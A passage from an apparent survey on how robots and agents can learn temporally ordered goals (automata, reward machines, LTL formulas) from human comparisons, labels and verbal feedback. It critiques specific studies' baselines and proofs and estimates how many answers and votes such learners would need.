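to the reward at each step, where g is the discount factor. In the corridor, with g = 1, the robot earns 0.5 when it reaches A and another 0.5 when it then reaches B. If it touches C after A, it loses the 0.5 again. The bonuses for a whole run add up to its final value minus its starting value. If dropping a key undoes the progress of picking it up, a robot therefore gains nothing by picking it up and dropping it repeatedly, as it would with a fixed bonus for each pickup.

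Smith and Wang tested their method in MiniGrid with feedback from real people. They report that it enabled agents to learn temporal tasks that "would otherwise remain unlearned". The abstract doesn't give the number of participants or comparisons, report success rates, or describe the tasks or baselines. The workshop, ICML 2025's Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment, had no proceedings and invited ongoing work, according to its *call for papers* (2025).

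The missing baselines are the most important gap. A learner without any information about the required order will fail at many temporal tasks, so a learner with almost any useful feedback would outperform it. A stronger baseline would be a reward network with memory, trained on the same comparisons. If the weighted automaton needed fewer answers than this network, that would be evidence that the automaton helps, and not just the feedback.

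### A preference oracle for games

PALS, by Fishell and colleagues, also learns to act from preferences, but its automaton represents the policy itself. Its teacher, a "preference oracle", is apparently a program, since the abstract mentions no human participants.

PALS uses Monte Carlo tree search to find moves that the oracle prefers to those of the current policy. This method simulates many possible continuations of a game and concentrates on the promising ones. Nobody has to approve a whole automaton, but failing to find better moves does not prove that none exist.

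A layer called a shield corrects the oracle whenever the current policy breaks a safety rule. With a human teacher, the system could only overrule the person's answers, and it would always have to give the written rule priority.

Besides the taxi game, Fishell and colleagues test PALS on other games and compare it with tree search alone and with Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning method. They sketch a proof that the learned policy is optimal under certain assumptions about the game. Since a program supplies the preferences, these tests provide no evidence about how well PALS would work with a person who makes mistakes or has limited patience.

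### When the automaton makes the comparisons

*RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) reverses the direction by starting with a DFA that describes the task. A program, not a person, uses the DFA to compare the robot's runs. A reward model learns from these comparisons, and the robot trains on the learned reward. The experiments therefore test whether a robot can learn from comparisons that reflect a temporal goal, but not whether a learner can infer the goal from people.

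Alinejad and colleagues want the designer to specify only which runs are better. The designer could instead turn the DFA directly into a reward machine, but would then have to choose the size of each reward, and a poor choice can lead to unwanted behaviour.

Their main scoring rule for a run x is

score(x) = w₁ · (subgoals completed in order) − w₂ · (distance to the next subgoal)

where w₁ is much larger than w₂. Suppose the weights are 100 and 1. A run that collects the key and ends six cells from the next subgoal scores 94, and one that ends only two cells away scores 98. A run that stops one cell short of the key scores −1. The program uses the scores only to rank the runs.

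An alternative rule adds up a value for each DFA transition in a run. The values come from an agent that has already learned the same task in a simpler environment, and each is the average future reward the agent expected when it made that transition. This lets knowledge from a small grid help on a larger one. However, if the values are positive, the sum can favour a long run over a short one that makes more progress. A third rule combines the scores from the first two.

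The reward model then learns from pairs of runs. For each pair, it tries to reduce the ranking loss

max(0, m − (R(better run) − R(worse run)))

where R is the discounted total of the learned rewards and m is a margin. With m = 1, a pair whose totals differ by 0.4 in the right direction has a loss of 0.6, and one whose totals differ by 1.5 has no loss. The learned reward depends on the robot's action and on both the world state and the DFA state. It can therefore value a delivery after a knock differently from one before it, provided that the DFA tracks the knock.

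In the static version, the robot first moves at random, the program compares these runs, and the reward model learns once from the comparisons. In the dynamic version, the program compares new runs each time the policy improves, so the model can also learn about stages that random movements rarely reach.

### What the RLAF experiments measured

Alinejad and colleagues tested both versions on six tasks. Four were grid worlds of 5 by 5 to 8 by 8 cells, with goals such as crafting a sword or collecting equipment before fighting a dragon. The other two involved a vehicle with limited energy on hilly ground and a warehouse robot that had to scan, collect and deliver an item. They measured reward against total environment steps. The dynamic version learned most efficiently in two of the grid worlds, and both versions were competitive with the baselines in the other two. On the vehicle and warehouse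 tasks, both versions outperformed all the baselines, which included a handwritten reward, a reward machine and a method based on LTL.

RLAF has an advantage over the baselines that is unrelated to preferences, because its score includes the distance to the next subgoal, while their rewards contain no such information about the layout. A robot whose score reflects its distance to the key should learn faster than one that only gets a reward on arrival. To isolate the effect of learning from comparisons, the researchers would have to give the baselines the same distances or remove them from RLAF's score.

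The paper also describes its baselines inconsistently. In the main text, the reward machine gives 1 for each correct transition, but in the appendix it gives 5, plus 10 for finishing and a penalty of 1 for subgoals out of order. The LTL method is supposed to assign a higher potential to states closer to success, but its printed formula uses the distance to success as the potential, which would penalize progress. This may be only a misprint, but if the code used the same formula, the baseline was unfairly weak.

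Alinejad and colleagues also checked whether high scores indicate good runs. For 200 runs of the dragon task, the scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the number of subgoals completed, partly because the formula they cite for the scores includes that number. In a more informative check, they took 200 unfinished runs, scored them by transition values alone, and let a trained policy continue from each endpoint 50 times. The policy completed the task in 94% of attempts from the higher-scoring half and 73% from the lower-scoring half.

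They also prove that the learned policy is close to optimal, but the proof assumes that training on comparisons brings the learned total reward for most runs close to the true total. A ranking loss cannot ensure this. Once the learned totals in every pair are in the right order and differ by at least the margin, doubling every learned reward keeps the loss at zero, but at most one of the two versions can match the true totals.

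### When nobody supplies the labels

RLAF and the weighted automata of Wang and Atanasov both require a labelling function. A person comparing videos can see a robot knock and then enter without one, but a learner that builds an automaton needs "knock" to be defined as an event and needs a record of when it occurred.

If the labels omit something people care about, more comparisons won't help. Suppose a hospital robot's system records deliveries but not knocks. A video in which the robot knocks before it delivers and one in which it just delivers may then produce the same word. If a nurse prefers the first, no automaton over these labels can reproduce that preference, because it would have to rank a word above itself. Repeated strict preferences between identical words would therefore suggest that a label is missing, though they could also mean that people are judging something other than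 the events, such as how smoothly the robot moves.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer the labels and the reward machine together from how an expert acts after different histories, without using comparisons. Their learner relies on the principle that if the expert acts differently in the same place after two histories, the reward machine must be in different states after those histories.

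In the corridor, an expert in cell 3 goes left at the start but goes right after it has visited cell 2, so the two histories must lead to different machine states. If we also assume that seeing the same label again never advances the machine, cell 2 must have a different label from cell 3, because otherwise the visit would not have changed the state. The learner can work this out without knowing that cell 2 is A or that A is part of the task.

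A SAT solver does this for all the cells at once. It solves for the label of each cell and the transitions of the machine, with a constraint for each pair of histories that must lead to different states. The solver may find that certain cells share a label, but it cannot name the label, so someone still has to recognize those cells as the pickup area. The rewards are calculated in a separate step, taken from earlier work.

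### The data that replace comparisons

This method needs much more information about behaviour than a set of videos would provide. The learner must have a complete model of the MDP, an upper limit on the number of machine states, and the probability of each of the expert's actions after every history up to a certain length. Shehab and colleagues prove that a length of

(number of world states) × (maximum number of machine states)²

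is always enough. To see why, imagine running the true machine and the learned one side by side. The formula counts the possible combinations of a world state and the states of the two machines. A longer history must repeat a combination, so we can cut out the loop between the repetitions without changing where the history ends. Any contradiction that appears in long histories therefore also appears in shorter ones.

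For 16 cells and four machine states, the formula gives 256 steps, but nine were enough for both test tasks, which used a 4-by-4 grid where the robot sometimes slipped. One task was to carry items from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone, and the other was to patrol four rooms in order. In both, the learner recovered the correct labels and transitions, apart from their names. But the number of histories grows exponentially with length, and the patrol task produced over 414 million pairs that had to lead to different states, of which the solver used only a sample.

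An active version therefore starts with shorter histories and chooses which longer ones to examine. It keeps a set of candidate machines and looks for pairs of histories on which they disagree. Ideally, half the candidates predict that both histories lead to the same machine state, and half predict different states. The learner then checks how the expert acts after both histories. For the patrol task, it started with 1,152 candidates from histories of six steps and checked up to 250 pairs for each additional step. With 200 candidates used to choose the pairs, about 97% of 30 trials reached the correct solution by 13 steps. When the learner chose pairs at random, an average of 378 candidates remained. The active version also cut the average running time from about two hours to one, and the memory for the pairs from 24.8 to 0.15 gigabytes.

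Each check requires the expert's exact action probabilities, which a person cannot state reliably. Shehab and colleagues suggest estimating them from recorded runs, but have not yet tested this when the labels are unknown. They describe the work as a foundation rather than a complete practical method, because it assumes a finite list of states rather than camera images.

Comparisons could in principle provide similar constraints. If a teacher ranks runs only by their final automaton states, a strict preference between two videos shows that the runs end in different states, even if nobody has labelled the events. But each such preference distinguishes only one pair of runs, and the active learner still used about 292,000 pairs for a patrol of four rooms.

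## How many human answers the methods need

A program can check 292,000 pairs of histories, but people are much slower. In the driving study by Karagulle and colleagues, 15 questions took up to 20 minutes, or up to 80 seconds each. At 80 seconds each, 100 answers would take a little over two hours and 10,000 would take about 220 hours.

### The systems side by side

The counts in the table come from tasks of different sizes, so they show only rough magnitudes. "Program" means a simulated teacher that already has the correct goal.

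| System | What it learns | What it starts with | Questions | Answers | Teacher | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and colleagues (2021) | Weights of a numeric reward | Features of a run | Comparisons | 15, plus a demonstration | 15 people | Tolerates them |
| Christiano and colleagues | A neural network as reward | Clips of the agent's behaviour | Comparisons | About 250 to 5,000 | People | Tolerates them |
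| Karagulle and colleagues (2024) | Weights of a safety rule | The rule | Comparisons | Up to 12 | 11 people | Tolerates them |
| Shah, Wadhwania and Shah | An LTL formula | A template | Yes or no | 3, plus two demonstrations | 27 people | Effect not measured |
| Roy and Huang | An LTLf formula | Its size, to within one | Yes or no | 16 on average | Program | One can eliminate the right formula |
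| Shah and colleagues | A DFA | The labels | Yes or no, comparisons, equivalence | 7 yes-or-no and 84 comparisons for a four-state DFA, plus equivalence queries | Program | Can drop contradictory ones |
| Hsiung and colleagues | A reward machine | The labels and possible rewards | Comparisons, equivalence | About 780 comparisons, plus up to 5 equivalence queries | Program | No correction |
| Rahmani and Fu | A preference automaton | The labels | Random comparisons | 10,000 or more | Program | No correction |

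The figure for Christiano and colleagues is 15 minutes to five hours of feedback divided by 3.6 seconds per answer. The figure for Hsiung and colleagues is the estimate for the largest table the corridor task could require.

The systems that people taught with a few answers all started with a list of features, a written rule or a template that already supplied much of the task. The systems that infer an unrestricted automaton got their answers from programs, which don't make mistakes or get tired. Smith and Wang used people's comparisons to learn a weighted automaton, but their abstract doesn't give the number of comparisons. So none of these studies shows how many comparisons a person needs to make to teach a DFA, a reward machine or a preference automaton.

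Environment steps also take time. Training a policy on one of REMAP's finished reward machines, for example, took up to 2 million steps. A simulator can run that many quickly, but a physical robot that takes one step per second would need 23 days. By comparison, 780 human answers at 80 seconds each take 17 hours. Collecting answers is therefore likely to take the most time in simulation, but on a physical robot the steps can take longer.

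### The smallest number that could be enough

A simple count shows how few answers a learner might need. Take a DFA with four states and three labels. Each state has three transitions, and each of these 12 transitions can lead to any of the four states. Each state can also be accepting or not. Renaming the three states other than the start state doesn't change the automaton, so we divide by 3! = 6:

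4¹² × 2⁴ / 3! ≈ 45 million

If every yes-or-no answer halved the 45 million candidate automata, 26 answers would leave only one. Some of these automata accept the same words, so the true minimum may be slightly lower.

The garden automaton that Rahmani and Fu tried to recover is larger. It has six states, which have a partial order instead of a yes-or-no mark. There are 6¹⁸ ways to choose the transitions and 209,527 possible preorders on six states. Dividing by 5! to account for renaming gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ candidates. However, a comparison has four possible answers (better, worse, equal or incomparable), so an ideal question would leave only a quarter of the candidates, and 29 such questions would be enough.

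Sometimes no question can come close to halving the possibilities. Suppose a robot has to open a lock by pressing three buttons in a secret sequence of six presses. There are 3⁶ = 729 possible sequences, so ten halvings would be enough. But if the learner can only ask whether a particular sequence is right, each "no" eliminates only that sequence, and finding the right one may take 728 questions.

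Comparisons can help here if the person values partial progress. Suppose the person ranks attempts by how many presses are right before the first mistake. The learner asks the person to compare pressing button 1 with pressing button 2. If the person prefers one, that button comes first, and if the two are equal, button 3 does. Repeating this for each press takes six comparisons. If the person considers all failures equally bad, however, comparing two wrong sequences eliminates only those two. The number of answers needed therefore depends on how the person ranks attempts as well as on the number of candidates.

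### Why random comparisons take so many more

Rahmani and Fu recovered the garden automaton from nine of ten samples of 200 words, with each word compared with half the others. This takes 10,000 comparisons if each pair counts once, or closer to 15,000 if partners are drawn at random for each word separately. Both numbers are more than 300 times the ideal 29.

Most of these comparisons are redundant. The 200 words fall into four groups, one for each outcome. Linking the words within the groups takes 196 "equal" answers, and ordering the groups takes four strict preferences, since the algorithm treats unlinked groups as incomparable. These 200 answers would give the learner the same information as comparing all 19,900 possible pairs. The learner can't identify the 200 comparisons in advance, but it could compare each new word with one member of each known group until it found a match. This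 would take fewer than 800 comparisons.

Random selection also misses rare pairs, such as two words that visit only tulips. A learner that chose which pairs to compare could link four such words with three comparisons.

The number of words is also larger than necessary. The conditions for guaranteed success require 19 short words (the empty word and three extensions for each of the six states) to occur as beginnings of words in the sample, along with some endings that distinguish the states. A random sample must be much larger to be likely to contain them all.

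Roy and Huang measured how hard such distinguishing words can be to find. In some runs, their learner stopped early with a wrong formula, and they tested these wrong formulas on random words. When any sequence of labels was allowed, 60 random words exposed all 44 wrong formulas. When the words had to come from a simulated robot taking random actions, 60 words exposed only 3 of 135, and 300 words exposed 21. The formulas that passed disagreed with the correct one on at most 0.2% of random runs. These errors could still matter, because a trained robot doesn't act randomly and may reach the rare situations much more often.

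The algorithm starts with no information about which tasks are likely, so it gives no preference to "tulips before another flower" over a six-state automaton that no gardener would want. An estimate of which tasks are plausible could further reduce the number of answers needed.

### The price of wrong answers

Suppose a person gives 500 answers and gets 10% of them wrong, which makes 50 mistakes. The simplest remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. With three votes, the majority is wrong if at least two are wrong:

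3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

This leaves about 14 wrong answers. Five votes leave about 4 but require 2,500 questions. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but a person who has misunderstood the task or can't see an important event in the video will make the same mistake again. The last column assumes that the person gets the same 25 of the 500 questions wrong every time and makes the other 25 mistakes at random.

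| Votes per question | Total questions | Wrong answers, independent mistakes | Wrong answers, half the mistakes recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 14 | 29 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 4 | 26 |
| 13 | 6,500 | 0.05 | 25 |

The guarantees for the methods of Hsiung and colleagues and of Rahmani and Fu hold only if every answer is right. If mistakes are independent, each question needs 13 votes for there to be a 95% chance that all 500 answers are right. No number of votes is enough if the same mistakes recur across votes.

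Yes-or-no methods can be just as fragile. Roy and Huang's learner deletes every formula that contradicts a label, so one wrong label can permanently delete the correct one. If a person mislabels 10% of runs, the chance of getting all 16 labels right is 19%. Roy and Huang leave noisy labels and a study with human users to future work.

A learner can deal with independent mistakes more cheaply by lowering the probability of a contradicted candidate instead of deleting it. A yes-or-no answer that is wrong 10% of the time carries at most

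1 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits

instead of 1 bit. For the 45 million DFAs, the ideal number of answers therefore rises from 26 to about 48. In the best case, a 10% error rate roughly doubles the number of questions instead of multiplying it by 13. The reward learners and the weighted safety rules already use probabilities in this way. Extending the idea to automata is harder because a program can't update 10¹⁷ probabilities one by one.

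### Questions that separate the candidates

Roy and Huang's learner asks for yes-or-no labels rather than comparisons, and it chooses each question so that the answer eliminates either its current formula or a competing one. With N different goals, it therefore needs at most N − 1 questions, but N can be in the millions. The lock example shows why a general guarantee can't be much better.

In the experiments, the learner did far better than this. For the smallest formulas, it generated about 200 candidates and used an average of 10.6 labels, including the ten random ones it started with. For the largest, it generated 3.9 million candidates and used 20.9 labels. Repeatedly halving 3.9 million candidates until one is left takes 22 answers, so the learner performed about as well as ideal halving, partly because many of the formulas are equivalent.

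Which rival the learner considered first made little difference. Choosing the word that split the candidates most evenly required 15.7 labels on average, against 16.2 for starting with the smallest rival. The stopping rule mattered much more. Roy and Huang also tested a learner that stopped if its formula was equivalent to the three highest-ranked rivals. It found the correct formula in all 100 runs when it compared every rival, but in only 64 when it ranked the most similar rivals first, because the top three were often the same formula written differently.

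The difficult part of using the same approach to choose comparisons for a preference automaton would be producing the candidates. Roy and Huang list all formulas up to a certain size, and a list of 31.4 million took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The garden problem has billions of times as many candidates, so a learner would have to generate a few at a time with a solver, as Shah and colleagues do for DFAs. Finding a useful comparison would then be easy. Running two six-state candidates side by side gives at most 36 combinations of states. The learner would check every two reachable combinations, at most 1,296 checks, to find two words that the candidates rank differently.

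### Prior knowledge from language models

A language model can supply an initial guess about what a person wants. If the guess gives the correct goal a probability P, the learner needs about log₂(1/P) ideal yes-or-no answers. With P = 1/100, the learner needs about 7 answers, compared with 26 without a guess. With P equal to one in a billion, it needs about 30, which is more than it would need without a guess. If P is zero, the learner can never find the goal.

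Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025) tried this for numeric preferences in *MAPLE*. A user describes the task in ordinary language, for example by asking for a safe and scenic route. The language model turns the description into several sets of weights over given concepts, such as safety, speed and scenery, and these sets form the prior. The user then answers comparison queries, and the method updates the probabilities of the sets as in ordinary reward learning.

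They also tried having the language model give a range for each weight and assigning zero probability outside it. If the true weight falls outside that range, the method can never learn it. This version did worse in both test environments, though they don't establish why.

In route planning on real road maps, a learner that used only comparisons correctly predicted 79% of preferences after five answers. Adding descriptions raised this to 85% to 88%, depending on the language model, but the advantage shrank with more answers. In a simulated household, one language model misread some instructions so badly that the robot's average excess cost was 3.90, compared with 1.40 using comparisons alone. The language models date from 2024, so newer ones may misread fewer instructions.

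The teacher was again a program, this time with 50 instruction templates in each of two styles. It gave no answer when two routes were too similar in what it weighted most. In route planning, it could answer about 64% of randomly chosen questions, but only 43% of those the learner rated most informative. This is probably because the selection rule scores a question by how unsure the person would be, averaged over the possible sets of weights. A question that shows the same route twice therefore gets the highest possible score, which is the same flaw that Bıyık and colleagues had found in volume removal. Mahmud and colleagues had a language model screen the questions for difficulty, which raised the share of answerable ones to 58%. An information-gain rule might have avoided selecting many of the difficult questions.

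The method could in principle learn a preference about order, because a concept can refer to a whole trajectory. But someone would first have to define a concept such as "knocks before delivering". If the automaton were unknown, the language model would need to propose formulas or automata instead of weights, and the learner would need to reserve some probability for goals the model didn't propose.

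### Answers in words

People can also give their answers in words. Suppose a task has ten events, and one of them must come before another. There are 90 possible rules of this form, so a sentence such as "knock before you deliver" can provide up to 6.5 bits, while a choice between two runs provides at most one bit. The learner benefits only if it interprets the sentence correctly.

In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with a robot arm in a toy kitchen. The person watches one run and says how to improve it, for example "move farther from the stove". A neural network maps runs and sentences to points in the same space, so adding the sentence's point to the run's point gives an imagined improved run. The method treats the feedback as a preference for the improved run over the original.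 It also assumes that the person mentioned the most important improvement, so it ranks the improved run above those that other sentences would have produced.

In one study, ten people taught a robot to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan. Each gave 20 answers in words and 20 comparisons, and half started with each method. Their survey scores were 23.9% higher on average for feedback in words. Answering in words also took 11.3% less time per question, despite the typing, because participants watched one run instead of two. Nine people found language time-efficient and one found comparisons time-efficient, but more people found comparisons convenient (eight, versus six for language). Participants also rated the robot's learned behaviour every five questions, and these ratings were significantly higher with language over the whole session.

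In another study with ten people, Hirota and colleagues compared well-chosen runs with random ones, using feedback in words for both. Survey scores were 8.3% higher for the chosen runs, but the difference in ratings of the robot's behaviour was not statistically significant. There were only 32 runs and each person saw 20, so the two methods had to show many of the same runs.

To get these savings, the researchers first had to collect 321 runs and 496 sentences to train the network, based on hand-chosen features such as speed and distance from the pan. The system is also limited to objects that appeared in its training. Its model of what people want adds up a reward for each step, so it has the same difficulty with order as the rewards in the nurse example. A sentence about knocking first would contain the right information, but the model cannot represent it.

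Roy and Huang use hints to apply verbal feedback directly to temporal goals. Their learner first asks what type of problem the person sees, such as a missing event, a wrong order or an unfinished task, and can then ask for the specific requirement. If the person identifies the type correctly and the learner searches the matching formulas first, the average number of labels falls from 16.2 to 14.6 for arbitrary words, and from 12.5 to 10.5 for words that can occur in a given environment.

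A wrong hint can hurt more than a correct one helps. With wrong answers about the type, the learner found the right formula in only 74 of 100 runs with arbitrary words and 43 of 80 in the environments. With a wrong specific requirement, it succeeded in 58 of 100 runs. The learner first searches only the formulas that match the hint and widens its search if none of them fits the labels, so it may settle on a wrong formula that happens to fit. Using hints only to decide which formulas to compare first avoids this risk, but it saved almost no labels. The experiments also assume that the person's words are translated correctly into a formula, which leaves out a likely source of error.

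### What the theorems guarantee

The bound for REMAP limits the number of comparisons needed when the teacher makes no mistakes. Other theorems allow noisy answers and measure how well the robot performs while it learns. They usually bound the regret, which here means the total amount, over T rounds, by which the robot's runs fall short of the best policy's expected result.

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, study a learner that produces two trajectories in each round and is told only which one the teacher prefers. They give algorithms whose regret, the total shortfall from the best policy, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even if the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities. With four times as many rounds, the regret roughly doubles and the average shortfall per round roughly halves. The theorem assumes that trajectories have a fixed length,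 that answers follow a model like Bradley-Terry, and that a trajectory's score is a weighted sum of known features.

These features can describe the whole trajectory, so the theorem covers some temporal goals. If the designer already has the corridor automaton, they can use one feature for each of the four states in which a run can end, and the learner only has to find four weights. If the automaton is unknown, the designer could add a feature for each of the 45 million possible DFAs, but the bound grows with d and would become too large to be useful.

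*A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the case of an unknown automaton. It lets the reward depend on an internal state that the learner can't fully observe, and reward machines are a special case. Without such a state, the learner would have to treat every history as a separate state. Four labels over 12 steps give almost 17 million histories, which the corridor automaton summarizes in four states. The paper gives regret and sample bounds for numerical feedback and a way to convert the regret bounds into bounds for comparisons. It also shows that a simple conversion fails because the regret can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. The bounds assume that the correct model belongs to a known class, and they get weaker as the class becomes more complex.

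Even a learner that has the correct formula may be unable to guarantee a good policy. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that a guarantee after finitely many environment steps is possible only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run satisfies the formula. "Reach A within 12 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach A" and "never touch C" don't if the run has no end.

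The following example shows why. A robot has to choose between two one-way doors. Behind one, A happens with a tiny probability p at each step, and behind the other it never happens. Given unlimited time, the correct door is certain to lead to A, however small p is. If p is one in a million, a robot that spends 1,000 training steps behind each door has a 99.9% chance of never seeing A, and then it can only guess. More training would help for this value of p, but p could always be smaller. If each run has only 12 steps, choosing the wrong door hardly matters, because even the correct one leads to A only about once in 83,000 runs.

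Using LTLf instead of LTL avoids the problem only if the runs have a maximum length, such as the 12 steps that the garden robot's battery allows. More human answers don't help, because the missing information is about the environment rather than the goal.

None of these theorems gives the number of comparisons needed to identify a preference automaton when the learner chooses the pairs and some outcomes are incomparable. Rahmani and Fu describe which samples are sufficient, but not how many questions it takes to obtain such a sample. The theorems also don't bound how many noisy comparisons are enough to identify the smallest correct reward machine without equivalence queries. The noise models also apply only when repeating a question brings new information, so they don't cover people who make the same mistake every time. Finally, all the bounds take the labels or the class of models as given,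 so they don't cover how many answers a learner needs to conclude that the person cares about an event missing from its labels.
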